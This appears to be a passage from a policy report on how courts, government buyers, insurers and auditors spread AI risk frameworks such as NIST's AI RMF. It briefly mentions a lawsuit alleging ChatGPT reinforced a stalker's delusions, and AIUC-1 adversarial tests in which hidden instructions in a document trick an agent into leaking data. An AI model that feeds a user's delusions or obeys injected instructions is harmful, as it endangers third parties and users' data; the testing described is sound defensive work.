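The allegations in a complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit, are unproven, but they show which benchmarks the plaintiff's lawyers consider useful. In Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), filed in San Francisco in April, a woman alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the delusions of a former boyfriend who was stalking her. According to the complaint, OpenAI closed his account in August 2025 after an automated system flagged it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, then reopened it the next day. She reported him in November. OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but, she alleges, did nothing.

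The complaint's factual allegations compare OpenAI's conduct with the company's own policies and do not mention NIST. Edelson PC uses the Usage Policies, which prohibited harassment and the profiling of individuals, to argue that OpenAI knew the man was misusing the product. It uses OpenAI's older rules for its models to argue that a safer design was feasible. According to the complaint, the 2022 rules required the model to refuse harmful requests and reject false premises, but OpenAI had dropped both safeguards by the time it released the model the man used.

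In *Office of the Attorney General, State of Florida v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026), filed in June, Florida accuses the company of deceptive marketing, negligence and defective design, among other things. The 83-page complaint names no NIST framework. The only outside benchmark it discusses at length is the federal law on children's online privacy, which is binding. The complaint also quotes OpenAI's advertising that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default", and alleges that the company squeezed months of testing into a week despite the requirements of its own Preparedness Framework. OpenAI could object that this framework deals with catastrophic risks, whereas most of the harms in the complaint are suicides, shootings and dependence on the chatbot.

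The pleadings in *Garcia*, the Character.AI case, also focused on the product and what its maker could foresee. Hurwitz and Lu describe them as centered on a minor's relationship with an AI companion and the lack of protective design features.

A company's own policy gives a plaintiff a clearer test than the AI RMF does. A policy that bans harassment, for example, is specific enough to compare with what happened, and the company can hardly deny that it applies. The policy may also show what the company knew. The drawback is that strict written policies give a company's opponents more to quote than vague ones do. Courts reduce this problem by treating internal standards only as evidence, so a company that falls short of an ambitious policy is not automatically liable.

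Two complaints and a summary of a third are a small sample, and NIST's frameworks could still appear later in these cases. Expert witnesses usually do their main work after both sides have exchanged documents, and they would then need an outside benchmark to explain what a careful developer does.

### How settlements and legal advice spread frameworks

Many cases end before any expert testifies. In January 2026, news outlets reported settlements in *Garcia* and related cases. The terms were undisclosed and still needed court approval. A settlement sets no precedent, but the threat of a trial can still change what companies do.

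Suppose the injured patient's claim against Company A is worth $5 million and lawyers on both sides give her a 40% chance of winning. Ignoring legal fees, a settlement of about $2 million would make sense. If the company could show a well-documented programme based on the AI RMF, the lawyers might lower their estimate to 30%, which would reduce the settlement to $1.5 million. The company would save $500,000 without any judge having ruled on the framework, solely because of what the lawyers believe a jury would think.

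Lawyers therefore have reason to recommend a framework before courts endorse it. Fryc advises companies to start using recognised frameworks now, arguing that the legal system already treats them as a baseline. The evidence for that claim is weak, but the advice may still be prudent for a company that can adopt a framework cheaply and intends to follow it.

The history of X-rays shows how fear of litigation can establish a practice. Physicists and doctors learned of X-rays in 1895, and American courts were admitting them as evidence by 1897, while many doctors still doubted their value. Hurwitz and Lu recount that advisers soon urged surgeons to take X-rays in difficult cases, if only to protect themselves, and the practice became standard. X-rays also helped surgeons treat patients, but a risk report that a company writes mainly for its lawyers is less certain to have a practical benefit.

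Legal advice could eventually make Fryc's stronger claim more accurate. If enough developers adopt the AI RMF because their lawyers expect courts to ask about it, an expert will be able to testify that careful developers customarily use it. A company that ignored the framework would then have to explain why, though under *The T.J. Hooper* one that followed it could still lose.

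## How do government and corporate buyers spread frameworks?

A lawsuit over Company A's missed penicillin allergy could take years and might settle before anyone examined how the company used the AI RMF. A hospital can ask about the framework before it buys, and reject the product if the answer is poor. The US government has used its power as a buyer most fully in cybersecurity, where it has begun requiring defence contractors to prove that they follow a NIST publication. Its contract terms for AI, in force since October 2026, use some of NIST's vocabulary but mostly serve other purposes.

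### From one contract to every customer

A buyer first writes a framework into a tender or contract. The supplier then decides whether to change its practice for that buyer alone or for all its customers. The contract may also contain a flow-down clause, which makes the supplier impose the buyer's requirements on its own suppliers.

Company A sells its record-summarising tool to 40 hospitals. Another hospital offers a contract worth $200,000 a year in profit, but it wants doctors to check 2,000 summaries before each annual release. At $20 a summary, the test costs $40,000 a year. Company A could test a separate version for the new customer, but maintaining two versions would cost another $60,000 a year. Selling the tested version to everyone is cheaper, so the original 40 hospitals also get a better-tested product, even though they didn't ask for the test.

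The calculation changes if the cost rises with the number of customers. Suppose the new hospital wants its data on separate servers, which cost $10,000 a year per hospital. Company A would pay $410,000 a year to do this for all 41 hospitals, but only $70,000 to do it for the new one, even if running the special arrangement added $60,000. If it chose the cheaper option, the other 40 hospitals would gain nothing. Tests, policies and staff training should therefore spread more easily than protections that a supplier has to pay for again with each customer.

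Flow-down clauses depend on bargaining power. If Company A builds its tool on a large developer's language model, the hospital can require Company A to impose the hospital's terms on that developer. But the developer may have millions of customers and no reason to negotiate with a small software company.

### SP 800-171 and the Pentagon's suppliers

NIST published SP 800-171 in June 2015 to protect "controlled unclassified information" held on the computers of contractors and other outside organisations. This information is sensitive but not secret, such as technical drawings of military equipment. The Pentagon made the document binding on its suppliers by contract and gave them until the end of 2017 to comply.

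At first the Pentagon mostly took its suppliers' word about their security. According to the department's own *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2025), the contract clause did not provide for checking a company's security before awarding a contract. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general examined a small group of contractors and found they did not consistently apply the required controls, including basic ones such as multifactor authentication. An interim rule in September 2020 introduced scored assessments, but most companies still assessed themselves.

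The scores run from −203 to 110, and the maximum equals the number of requirements in the version of SP 800-171 that the Pentagon uses. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts company with Army and Air Force contracts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its score was −142. According to the Justice Department, MORSECORP did not correct its entry until June 2023, three months after it received a government subpoena. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle a case under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from contractors that deceive it. The case shows that a self-assessment can be far from accurate, but one settlement is little evidence of how many contractors inflate their scores.

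The Pentagon had already begun work on a remedy, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme (CMMC). Friedman (2025), in *CMMC final rule goes into effect*, dates the start to 2019 and describes a 2021 review that led to changes. The programme now has three levels. Companies that handle only basic contract information assess themselves at Level 1. Level 2 is based on the 110 requirements of SP 800-171, as Red River's *CMMC Final Rule* explains. Some Level 2 contracts allow self-assessment, while others require certification by an accredited outside assessor. Government assessors conduct Level 3 assessments.

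Since 10 November 2025 the Pentagon has been adding these requirements to contracts in stages. Mondaq's *Department of Defense Releases Long Anticipated Final Rule* lists 10 November 2026 as the start of the second phase, when outside certification becomes a more regular condition of Level 2 contracts. The requirements are due to apply to all relevant contracts in November 2028. Contracting officers must look up each bidder in a database, which the Pentagon expects to take about five minutes, and may not award a contract to a bidder without the required status. A senior company official must also affirm every year that the company still complies.

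The Pentagon estimates, largely from assumptions, that the programme will eventually affect 337,968 organisations. It counted 28,164 companies that win relevant contracts in an average year, then assumed two bidders for each contract and five subcontractors for each bidder. With two subcontractors per bidder, the estimate would fall by half. Some firms also bid for or supply several contracts, so the method could count them more than once. About 68% of the total are small organisations, most of which the programme has not yet affected. BDO's *Defense Contractors Face a New Reality* gives the official projections for small firms as 1,104 in the first year, 5,565 in the second, 18,554 in the third and 229,818 by the fourth.

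The requirements also reach organisations that few people would call defence companies. EDUCAUSE's *DFARS Changes to Integrate CMMC Requirements Effective November 10* (2025) warned universities that they could lose the chance to compete for some military research contracts if they had not completed the necessary assessment. Public comments on the rule mentioned furniture makers and medical device suppliers. Ohio's data-breach law lets businesses earn legal protection by following SP 800-171, even if they have no defence contracts.

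CMMC's flow-down terms cover subcontractors that handle the protected information on their own systems. The Pentagon has no contract with these firms and does not track them, so it relies on the main contractor to make sure they comply. The main contractor cannot see their entries in the government's database, but a subcontractor can choose to share its results, and the Pentagon suggests using a screenshot to do so.

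A contractor can also limit how far the requirements spread inside its own business, because the scope of the assessment depends on which computer systems it chooses to handle defence information. A manufacturer could build a small secure network for its military work and leave the rest of the company unchanged. Company A faced this choice over separate servers. The number of certified companies may therefore overstate how much security their civilian customers gain.

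### What federal buyers ask of AI suppliers

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for federal agencies, told them in a 2025 memorandum, M-25-22, to include certain terms in their AI contracts. A July 2025 executive order also required any language model that agencies buy to follow "unbiased AI principles", meaning that it is truthful and politically neutral.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that other agencies use, drew on both when it wrote a standard AI clause. *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces the clause to the OMB memorandum. GSA published drafts in March and June 2026 and released the final text at the end of September.

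| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the AI RMF | Documentation "consistent with" its guidelines, on request | Source for the definitions of roles in the supply chain | Flow-down terms list four tasks that the AI RMF also describes |
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow the unbiased AI principles | Contractors must "ensure" compliance | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
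| Foreign AI | Banned | Contractors must "maximize the use" of US-controlled models | Foreign-control terms need not flow down to fully open models or open-source components |
| Suppliers covered | Every provider of the AI system | Four types of supplier, each with its own terms | Subcontractors that handle government data |

The AI RMF had a small part even in the first draft. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) listed it among the documents that officials could request, and called only for "existing commercial documentation" such as system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models. Company A could probably have satisfied that item by describing its test of 50 summaries.

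By June, GSA was taking definitions from the framework. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explain in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the draft defined developers, operators and other suppliers by reference to an appendix of the AI RMF. GSA later dropped those definitions. But according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the final clause flows down to subcontractors that carry out AI design, development, deployment, or operation and monitoring. The AI RMF's appendix has the same four headings. GSA therefore kept NIST's names for the work, which helps lawyers decide whom a contract covers but does not make anyone manage risk better.

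A large buyer can also spread weaker safety practices, and some of GSA's March terms could have done so. The draft gave the government a licence to use a system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's discretionary policies. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) notes that the draft followed the government's public break with the AI developer Anthropic. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that GSA had removed both terms by June. If the terms had stayed, a developer that wanted to maintain a single version of its model would have had a reason to relax its limits for everyone.

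Contractors also disputed how far down the supply chain the clause should apply. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, called the June terms unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Such a developer may not know that a contractor is using its model. In the final version, subcontractors have duties only if they handle government data, which is close to what the chipmaker Nvidia had requested (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The main contractor remains responsible for the clause and must use its best efforts to vet the others.

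GSA removed most references to the unbiased AI principles, but suppliers must still provide documents about them on request. The government can also test a model for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will (2026) in *'Hallelujah'* that she did not know exactly what that phrase meant. Like the AI RMF, the phrase sets no threshold, but the clause lets the government run its own tests and suspend the model at any time.

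### Private contracts and questionnaires

Companies and hospitals can copy the government's terms into their own contracts. In a blog post, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Zava (2026) recommends that private buyers borrow the structure of GSA's clause, under which a supplier gives notice of a model change and lets the buyer access and test the new model. The March draft set the minimum access period at 30 days for a major new version and 15 for a minor one. A hospital with such a term could test Company A's new version on a sample of its own patient records before relying on it. But Zava warns private buyers not to assume that they have GSA's bargaining power.

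Private buyers more often send a questionnaire. Few figures are available on how many of these ask about the AI RMF, or how often a poor answer loses a supplier the sale. Shared questionnaires like the hospital sector's save suppliers from answering the same question in many different forms, but they also make it easy to reuse unchecked answers. MORSECORP misreported its security to the federal government, which could sue it under the False Claims Act, but a hospital has less power to uncover a false answer. Many buyers therefore also ask for outside evidence, such as a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant assesses a supplier's controls.

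### Are buyers fit to regulate technology?

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a law professor at the University of Bristol, argues that public buyers should not have this job. In *External oversight and mandatory requirements for public sector digital technology adoption* (2023), he writes about governments in the EU and the UK that adopt digital technology for their own use. His first objection is that officials may lack the expertise. He predicts that those who cannot specify what a safe system requires will ask bidders for a general plan to assess its impact, perhaps based on a private standard. The technology industry has great influence over the bodies that write such standards, so the government ends up relying on controls chosen by the firms it means to regulate.

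The second problem is a lack of independence, which expertise would not solve. An agency that wants a new system has a reason to accept a weak assessment of it. Defects also often appear only after the agency has used the system to make decisions about people, so those it harms may find out too late.

Sanchez-Graells would give the gatekeeping role to a new regulator, independent of both industry and politicians. It would approve standards or write its own, and public bodies would need its permission before adopting a technology. Even after the EU's AI Act, Sanchez-Graells (2024), in *Public Procurement of Artificial Intelligence*, still calls gatekeeping a role that procurement "cannot effectively carry out", and doubts that technical standards and model contract clauses will help much. EU law also stops public buyers from insisting on a particular certificate, since they generally have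 to accept other proof that a bidder meets the requirement.

CMMC is the best reply because it divides the work. NIST, a public agency with its own technical staff, wrote the requirements. Outside assessors check many of the companies that handle the most sensitive information. The contracting officer only has to look up the result, so they need no cybersecurity expertise and have little room to favour a convenient supplier. Sanchez-Graells doubts that certification is much better than self-regulation, partly because industry can capture the standards behind it, but that objection is weaker when a public agency writes them.

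The reply works less well for AI. An assessor can check whether a contractor uses multifactor authentication, but the AI RMF has no comparable list of pass-or-fail requirements. Even for security, the Pentagon took more than ten years after NIST's publication to make outside certification routine.

GSA's experience partly supports both sides. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, proposed a three-part test for deciding which information about the government's use of AI deserves protection, and the final clause contains a similar test. Buyers can evidently get expertise they lack by asking for comments. But suppliers used the same consultation to narrow their duties, as Sanchez-Graells would expect, and the neutrality terms came from an executive order that GSA had to follow. The regulator he proposed might have resisted both pressures. The US has no such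 body, so for now the practical alternative to an imperfect contract term is often no requirement.

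## Do insurers enforce AI standards?

Hospitals can ask Company A whether its record-summarising tool follows the AI RMF, but they have little power to check the answer. The company's insurer has a stronger reason to check, because it may have to pay the patient who reacted to penicillin. Marchant therefore suggested that insurers could make risk management a condition of cover. Cyber insurance is a close precedent for AI, and insurers there enforced little until ransomware losses grew. Many insurers are still deciding how far to cover AI. The most developed attempt to tie cover to an AI standard comes from a start-up that wrote the standard itself.

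### Four ways to put pressure on a policyholder

An insurer can ask about a practice on its application form, charge less to companies that follow it, make it a condition of the policy, or exclude certain losses from cover.

Application questions work only if they concern things that affect losses and the insurer can check the answers. "Do you follow the AI RMF?" would be a poor question, since Company A and its more careful rival, Company B, could both say yes. An insurer would learn more by asking how many summaries doctors checked before the last release.

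To set a useful discount, the insurer has to know how much a practice reduces claims. Suppose Company A pays $250,000 a year for its policy and the insurer expects to pay out $200,000 in claims. Checking another 1,950 summaries would cost $39,000 and halve the claims. An insurer that knew this could take $50,000 off the premium. Company A would be $11,000 better off after paying for the checks, and the insurer would collect $50,000 less but pay out $100,000 less. An insurer that didn't know this might offer a cautious 10% discount for good testing. That $25,000 would not cover the checks, so the discount alone would not persuade Company A to run them.

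Insurers need many claims to learn how much a practice reduces them. If 2% of insured companies make a claim each year and a practice cuts that to 1%, an insurer would need a year's records on about 2,300 companies that follow the practice and 2,300 that don't. Even then, it would have only an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, and the difference might arise because the companies that follow the practice are more careful in other ways. AI developers may also replace their models several times before an insurer collects that much data.

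A policy condition is harsher, because the insurer can refuse a claim if the company did not do what it promised. The condition has to be specific enough for a court to tell whether the company met it, so a bare promise to follow the AI RMF would be a poor choice. The insurer will also lose some customers to rivals that don't impose the condition.

An insurer can write an exclusion without any claims data. The insured company then bears that type of loss itself, which gives it some reason to be careful. But an exclusion promotes a framework only if the insurer will restore the cover for companies that follow the framework.

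### What cyber insurers did

Cyber insurance covers the costs of data breaches, ransomware and similar incidents. Woods and Moore's 2019 paper, *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*, reviewed the evidence on whether it improved security. They interviewed nine underwriters (the people who decide which risks an insurer accepts) in the Lloyd's of London market, and drew on other researchers' studies of application forms, regulatory filings and claims. Nine interviews can't show how common a practice was, but the filings help check what insurers say about themselves.

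Insurers asked about security, but one study of 44 application forms found that they collected very little information about companies' technical systems. Another study, of 24 forms, found that many skipped entire sections of well-known security standards. Large companies often avoided the forms because their brokers arranged meetings or phone calls instead, and some questions went unanswered.

Insurers' prices only loosely reflected companies' security. Of the pricing formulas that insurers had filed with US regulators, 45% did not include security. The London underwriters gave discounts for their overall impression of a company's security but could not put a figure on any single control. One said that accreditation to a standard did not earn a "massive discount". Woods and Moore doubt that discounts could do much to encourage companies to adopt controls, since most controls cost far more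 than a company would save on its premium.

Insurance contracts rarely contained security duties. In *Columbia Casualty v. Cottage Health System*, an insurer refused to pay because its customer had kept factory default settings and used software too old to receive security updates, despite stating otherwise on its application. It was the first case of its kind, and many observers thought Cottage should have negotiated the security terms out of the policy.

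Woods and Moore blame competition for much of this. Brokers steered applicants towards the insurers with the least demanding applications. They also usually earn a percentage of the premium, so they gain more by negotiating broad cover than by negotiating a cheaper policy with stricter duties. The payment card industry avoided the problem by writing a common security standard and controlling access to its networks, so a shop that rejects the standard cannot take card payments. Insurers that cooperated in the same way would probably break competition law.

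Ransomware, with which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment, changed the cyber insurance market. In *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance*, Woods argues that applicants had long sought out underwriters with the lowest standards and prices, and that ransomware created room for insurers that could price the risk accurately and push customers towards better security. Insurers came to insist mainly on specific controls, such as multifactor authentication and offline backups, rather than a complete framework like NIST's. These controls are easier to check. An underwriter can ask about multifactor authentication in one line, and an investigator can often tell after a break-in whether the answer was true.

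Scholars disagree about whether insurers can do a regulator's job. The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation* argues that government regulators generally have no better information than insurers and are not paid for performance. Sceptics answer that insurance makes companies less careful, because someone else pays for their mistakes. Much of an insurer's effort to reduce risk may only offset this carelessness, leaving a policyholder no safer than without a policy.

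The history of cyber insurance mostly supports the sceptics. Woods and Moore called it "a weak form of governance" and thought it worked best after an attack, when insurers pay for lawyers and other specialists who limit the damage. Insurers later showed that they could demand more, but only after ransomware had cost them money.

### Exclusions and cover for AI

Older liability policies often do not mention AI, so by default they may cover harm it causes. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to end this "silent" cover for generative AI by adding one of three optional exclusions to their general liability policies. Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office drafts template policies for the industry, wrote the exclusions.

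The broadest of Verisk's three exclusion forms for generative AI removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injury and damage from a company's products or completed work. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses.

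A tool that writes summaries of patient records meets that definition. If Company A's insurer added the broadest form, the policy would not pay for the patient's reaction to penicillin. A policy with that form would not pay for the same injury at Company B either, even though Company B's doctors checked 2,000 summaries, because the exclusion depends on the technology and not on how carefully it was tested.

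In 2025, the insurer Berkley introduced a wider "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover company directors, professional errors and fiduciary duties. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes the exclusion as extending even to a company's policies and procedures on AI. A company sued over how it adopted the AI RMF might therefore have no cover.

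It is not clear how many insurers use these exclusions. A Verisk vice president who helped write the three forms told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he did not know. A lawyer who works on insurance disputes had seen more insurers file them with state regulators. Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (2026) also calls generative AI a "very big topic", based on a review of more than 40,000 forms that insurers filed between January and late April. But filing a form only prepares an insurer to use it, and insurers may hesitate to do so because a customer that relies on AI throughout its business could prefer a rival's policy.

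Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their wording instead of adding exclusions, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). QBE, for example, still covers conventional cyber incidents caused by AI. A loss is harder to classify when there is no attacker and an AI agent causes it using access its owner deliberately gave it. Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) adds that a fault in one shared platform could lead to claims from many customers at once, and that some insurers are discussing exclusions for such events. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* warns that insurers are narrowing each type of policy separately, so a company could have a loss that none of its policies fully covers.

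Other policies cover AI failures directly. Munich Re, AXA XL and the start-up Armilla sell cover against underperforming models, false outputs and intellectual property infringement. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that standalone AI liability policies have limits of $2 million to $50 million and annual premiums of a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand.

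The insurers that sell these policies have the most reason to examine how a customer tests its models, but they have few past claims from which to learn which tests matter. Lawsuits will provide some data. A study by the insurance broker Gallagher found that AI-related cases rose by 137% from 2024 to 2025. But 23% of the cases were about patents or copyright, and an insurer would learn little from those about whether better testing prevents injuries.

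### AIUC-1, a standard from an insurance start-up

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which launched publicly in July 2025, offers a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, together with a certificate and insurance. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* counts more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. LRQA, a certification company that works with AIUC, says the standard puts into practice principles from NIST's AI RMF and other frameworks. Some of NIST's advice may therefore reach insurers in a more testable form.

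AIUC-1 requires adversarial tests, in which testers try to make an agent fail, for example by hiding instructions in a document to trick it into leaking data. *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), by Mindgard, which sells such testing, reports that the test library contains more than 5,000 scenarios, many of them variations on the same attack. A certificate lasts 12 months, but to keep it, a company must have its agent retested every quarter. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter, and in January 2026 it added controls for voice agents.

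A hospital could learn more from these tests than from a supplier's statement that it follows the AI RMF, but the hospital would need to read the certificate's scope. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent" and that the supplier decides which agent to certify. Suppose Company A sold one agent that drafts summaries and another that orders repeat prescriptions. It could certify the first and advertise the certificate to hospitals buying the second.

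At least seven companies have obtained an AIUC-1 certificate, though the full number is unclear. KPMG, which has one for its own agentic system, also names Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable. Mindgard says the voice company ElevenLabs was the first to be certified and bought the first insurance policy based on the standard. In November, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported that BlackLine, a financial software company, had also been certified. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recognises certified companies in its public registry, which makes a supplier's claim easier to check.

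AIUC-1 may spread faster through accountants than through insurance. In October, Bramwell (2026) reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that AIUC had partnered with the AICPA, the US accountants' institute. Their joint offering pairs the certificate with a SOC 2 report, which many buyers already request.

Critics object that AIUC has too many roles. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, issues the certificates and sells insurance based on them. Zeltser reports that it also runs the technical tests, although Mindgard says the auditors do. The security researcher Zack Korman argues that this arrangement creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares it to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and ratings became inflated. Auditors also have a conflict of interest, because the companies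 they assess choose them and can take repeat business elsewhere. Companies will have more choice as AIUC accredits more firms, such as Sensiba in November (Sensiba, 2026).

AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt their own insurance business. That gives them an incentive that a rating agency lacks, but it may be weak. According to Mindgard, AIUC is not a licensed insurer. It prices and arranges policies for licensed partners, reportedly including Beazley, and earns commission that may depend partly on claims. Suppose AIUC earned $20,000 on a policy, plus a $5,000 bonus if claims stayed low. A $1 million claim would cost the insurer $1 million but AIUC only the bonus, although the insurer might end the partnership if such claims continued. A company can also buy the certificate without the insurance, and then AIUC has no commission at stake.

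An independent accreditor would reduce the conflict. Outside bodies already accredit certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that assessors of AI should disclose their commercial relationships and undergo independent quality review. Desai runs Schellman, the first auditor that AIUC accredited, and so profits from AIUC-1 but could also gain from stricter rules on who may audit.

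Competition could weaken AIUC-1 even if AIUC resolved the conflict. A company that finds the quarterly tests too expensive may be able to buy cover from Munich Re or Armilla instead, much as brokers once steered applicants towards cyber insurers that asked fewer questions.

### Insurers as users of AI

Insurers also use AI, for example to set prices and handle claims, and state regulators supervise this use. The rules insurers must follow for their own AI are separate from anything they ask of the companies they cover. An insurer could follow all of those rules and still sell Company A a policy without asking how the company tests its tool.

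The main document is a model bulletin that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' association, adopted in December 2023. The NAIC expects insurers to have a written programme, proportionate to the risk, for AI that makes or supports decisions affecting consumers. Carrier Management (2023) notes that the bulletin is not a model law or regulation. The NAIC (2026) reports that 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted it by 1 May 2026, when four other states had their own rules or guidance.

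State regulators examine insurers much as federal agencies examine banks, so the bulletin has a source of pressure that the AI RMF lacks. Twelve states spent much of 2026 testing a common set of questions about AI, some of them in examinations they had already planned. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* explains that the questions are not a certification programme, a rating system or a new law. The regulators hoped to adopt a final version at their autumn meeting.

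Minutes in the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) show how examiners might tell whether an insurer's AI programme works in practice. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' financial strength, told the regulators in August that an insurer should be able to give an example of a person challenging an AI system's result, changing it or stopping the process. He considered a monitoring dashboard weak evidence if it never leads to a change. SR 11-7 had a similar test of reviewers' influence, based partly on whether the bank changed its models after they objected. Imsirovic said he had drawn on model risk standards, so some of banking's ideas probably reached the insurance regulators through him.

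He also told them that when asked about governance, insurers most consistently answered that a human was in the loop. He had mostly heard this in conversation and had seen little documentation.

Connecticut has proposed going further, by requiring insurers to keep testing the AI they use in underwriting and claims and to be able to halt unauthorised actions (Rodriguez, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, 4 December 2026). Insurers that did this might learn better questions to ask Company A, but they would still have to decide whether asking was worth the risk of losing its business.

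## What do auditors do with frameworks written as advice?

A hospital or insurer that doubts Company A's answers can ask it for an outside auditor's report. But an auditor needs something definite to check, and NIST's AI RMF mostly offers advice. Someone first has to turn the advice into controls, which are specific procedures for a company to carry out, and decide what evidence would show that the company carried them out. This makes a company's claims easier to check, though the auditor may check things that matter less than what NIST had in mind.

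### From advice to evidence

An auditor's conclusion is of little use if another competent auditor could easily have reached the opposite one. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed US companies, adopted a definition of suitable criteria from the accountants' professional standards. Under its rule (Federal Register, 2003), a framework must be free from bias, allow reasonably consistent measurement, omit nothing that would change the conclusion, and be relevant to the subject.

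The AI RMF would probably fail the test of consistent measurement, because one auditor might accept Company A's check of 50 summaries and another might insist on 2,000.

Words such as "consider" and "where appropriate" are hard to audit. An auditor cannot observe whether managers considered a risk, so she asks for a record that they did, such as the minutes of a meeting. If the guidance says "where appropriate", she asks for a written reason for each item the company left out. An infrastructure operator in Montana, for example, could show an auditor a page of minutes as evidence that its policy "considers" guidance such as NIST's.

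One outcome in the AI RMF's measure function is that users and affected communities can report problems and appeal a system's results, and that the organisation builds what it learns into its evaluations. Suppose Company A adopts a control that requires a safety manager to review every error report from a hospital within five working days and record a decision. Doctors send 300 reports in a year. The auditor reads the procedure, picks 25 reports at random and checks each for a date, a reviewer and a decision. If the manager missed the deadline on 30 of the 300, there is a 94% chance that the sample includes at least one late review. This is a reasonable test of the control, but it doesn't check whether people can appeal the system's results or whether Company A uses the reports in its evaluations, both of which are part of the outcome NIST described.

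| Part of the outcome | What the auditor might ask for | What she could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Users can report problems | The procedure, the log and the records of 25 reports | Errors that doctors did not notice or report |
| Affected people can report problems and appeal | A contact address on the company's website | Patients who do not know that software summarised their records |
| Feedback informs evaluations | Minutes of a quarterly meeting about the reports | Whether anyone changed the tests afterwards |

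The unreported errors are the biggest loss. With an error rate of 2%, Company A's tool makes about 2,000 serious errors a year. Even if each of the 300 reports concerned a different one, about 1,700 would never reach the log. The audit would also be easier to pass if doctors reported fewer errors, because the manager would have fewer deadlines to miss.

### How COSO became the benchmark for listed companies

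Accountants have turned a voluntary framework into an audit benchmark before. In 1992 the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations (COSO), a private group backed by accounting and finance associations, published a framework for internal control that companies were free to ignore. *A Layperson's Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting (ICFR)*, from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of listed companies, explains that the framework covered controls over a company's operations and legal compliance as well as its financial reporting. Wolters Kluwer (2025), which sells compliance software, says people commonly misunderstand the framework as dictating which controls a company should have. Companies design their own controls and often list them in a "control matrix" beside the risks they address.

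After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It required managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting every year, and auditors to attest to that assessment. The SEC's first draft of the rule implementing this requirement contained no criteria for judging the controls. Everyone who commented on the omission wanted criteria, so that investors could compare companies, and several asked the SEC to adopt the COSO framework or at least declare it suitable. The final rule required managers to use a "suitable, recognized control framework" from a body that had consulted the public. The SEC wrote that COSO qualified but did not require it, and gave Canadian and English frameworks as other examples.

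Nearly all companies chose COSO. Audit Analytics found in *Adopting the 2013 COSO Framework* that 99% of audited reports on internal control relied on COSO's 2013 edition in 2016, up from 82% a year earlier. It also found that in 2017 only two companies with audited reports still used the 1992 edition, and six did not name a framework. But among companies whose managers reported without an auditor's opinion, only 70% had adopted the new edition. This gap is consistent with the idea that auditors keep companies up to date, but the companies without an auditor's opinion are mostly smaller and may have fewer staff to follow such changes, which could also explain it.

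The SEC also added a threshold for failure, which COSO lacked. Managers may not call their controls effective if they find a "material weakness", a flaw that leaves more than a fairly low risk that a significant error in the accounts will go undetected. They must test whether controls work and keep the evidence, and the SEC warned that just asking staff would generally not be enough. Accountants still have to judge what is significant, but they can compare the dollar size of an error in the accounts with the company's profits, while they have no such common scale for a missing allergy.

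COSO's framework was meant to cover controls over operations, legal compliance and financial reporting. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act's audit requirement covered only financial reporting, so the other two got no comparable push. An AI framework could be narrowed in the same way if auditors concentrated on the parts they found easiest to test.

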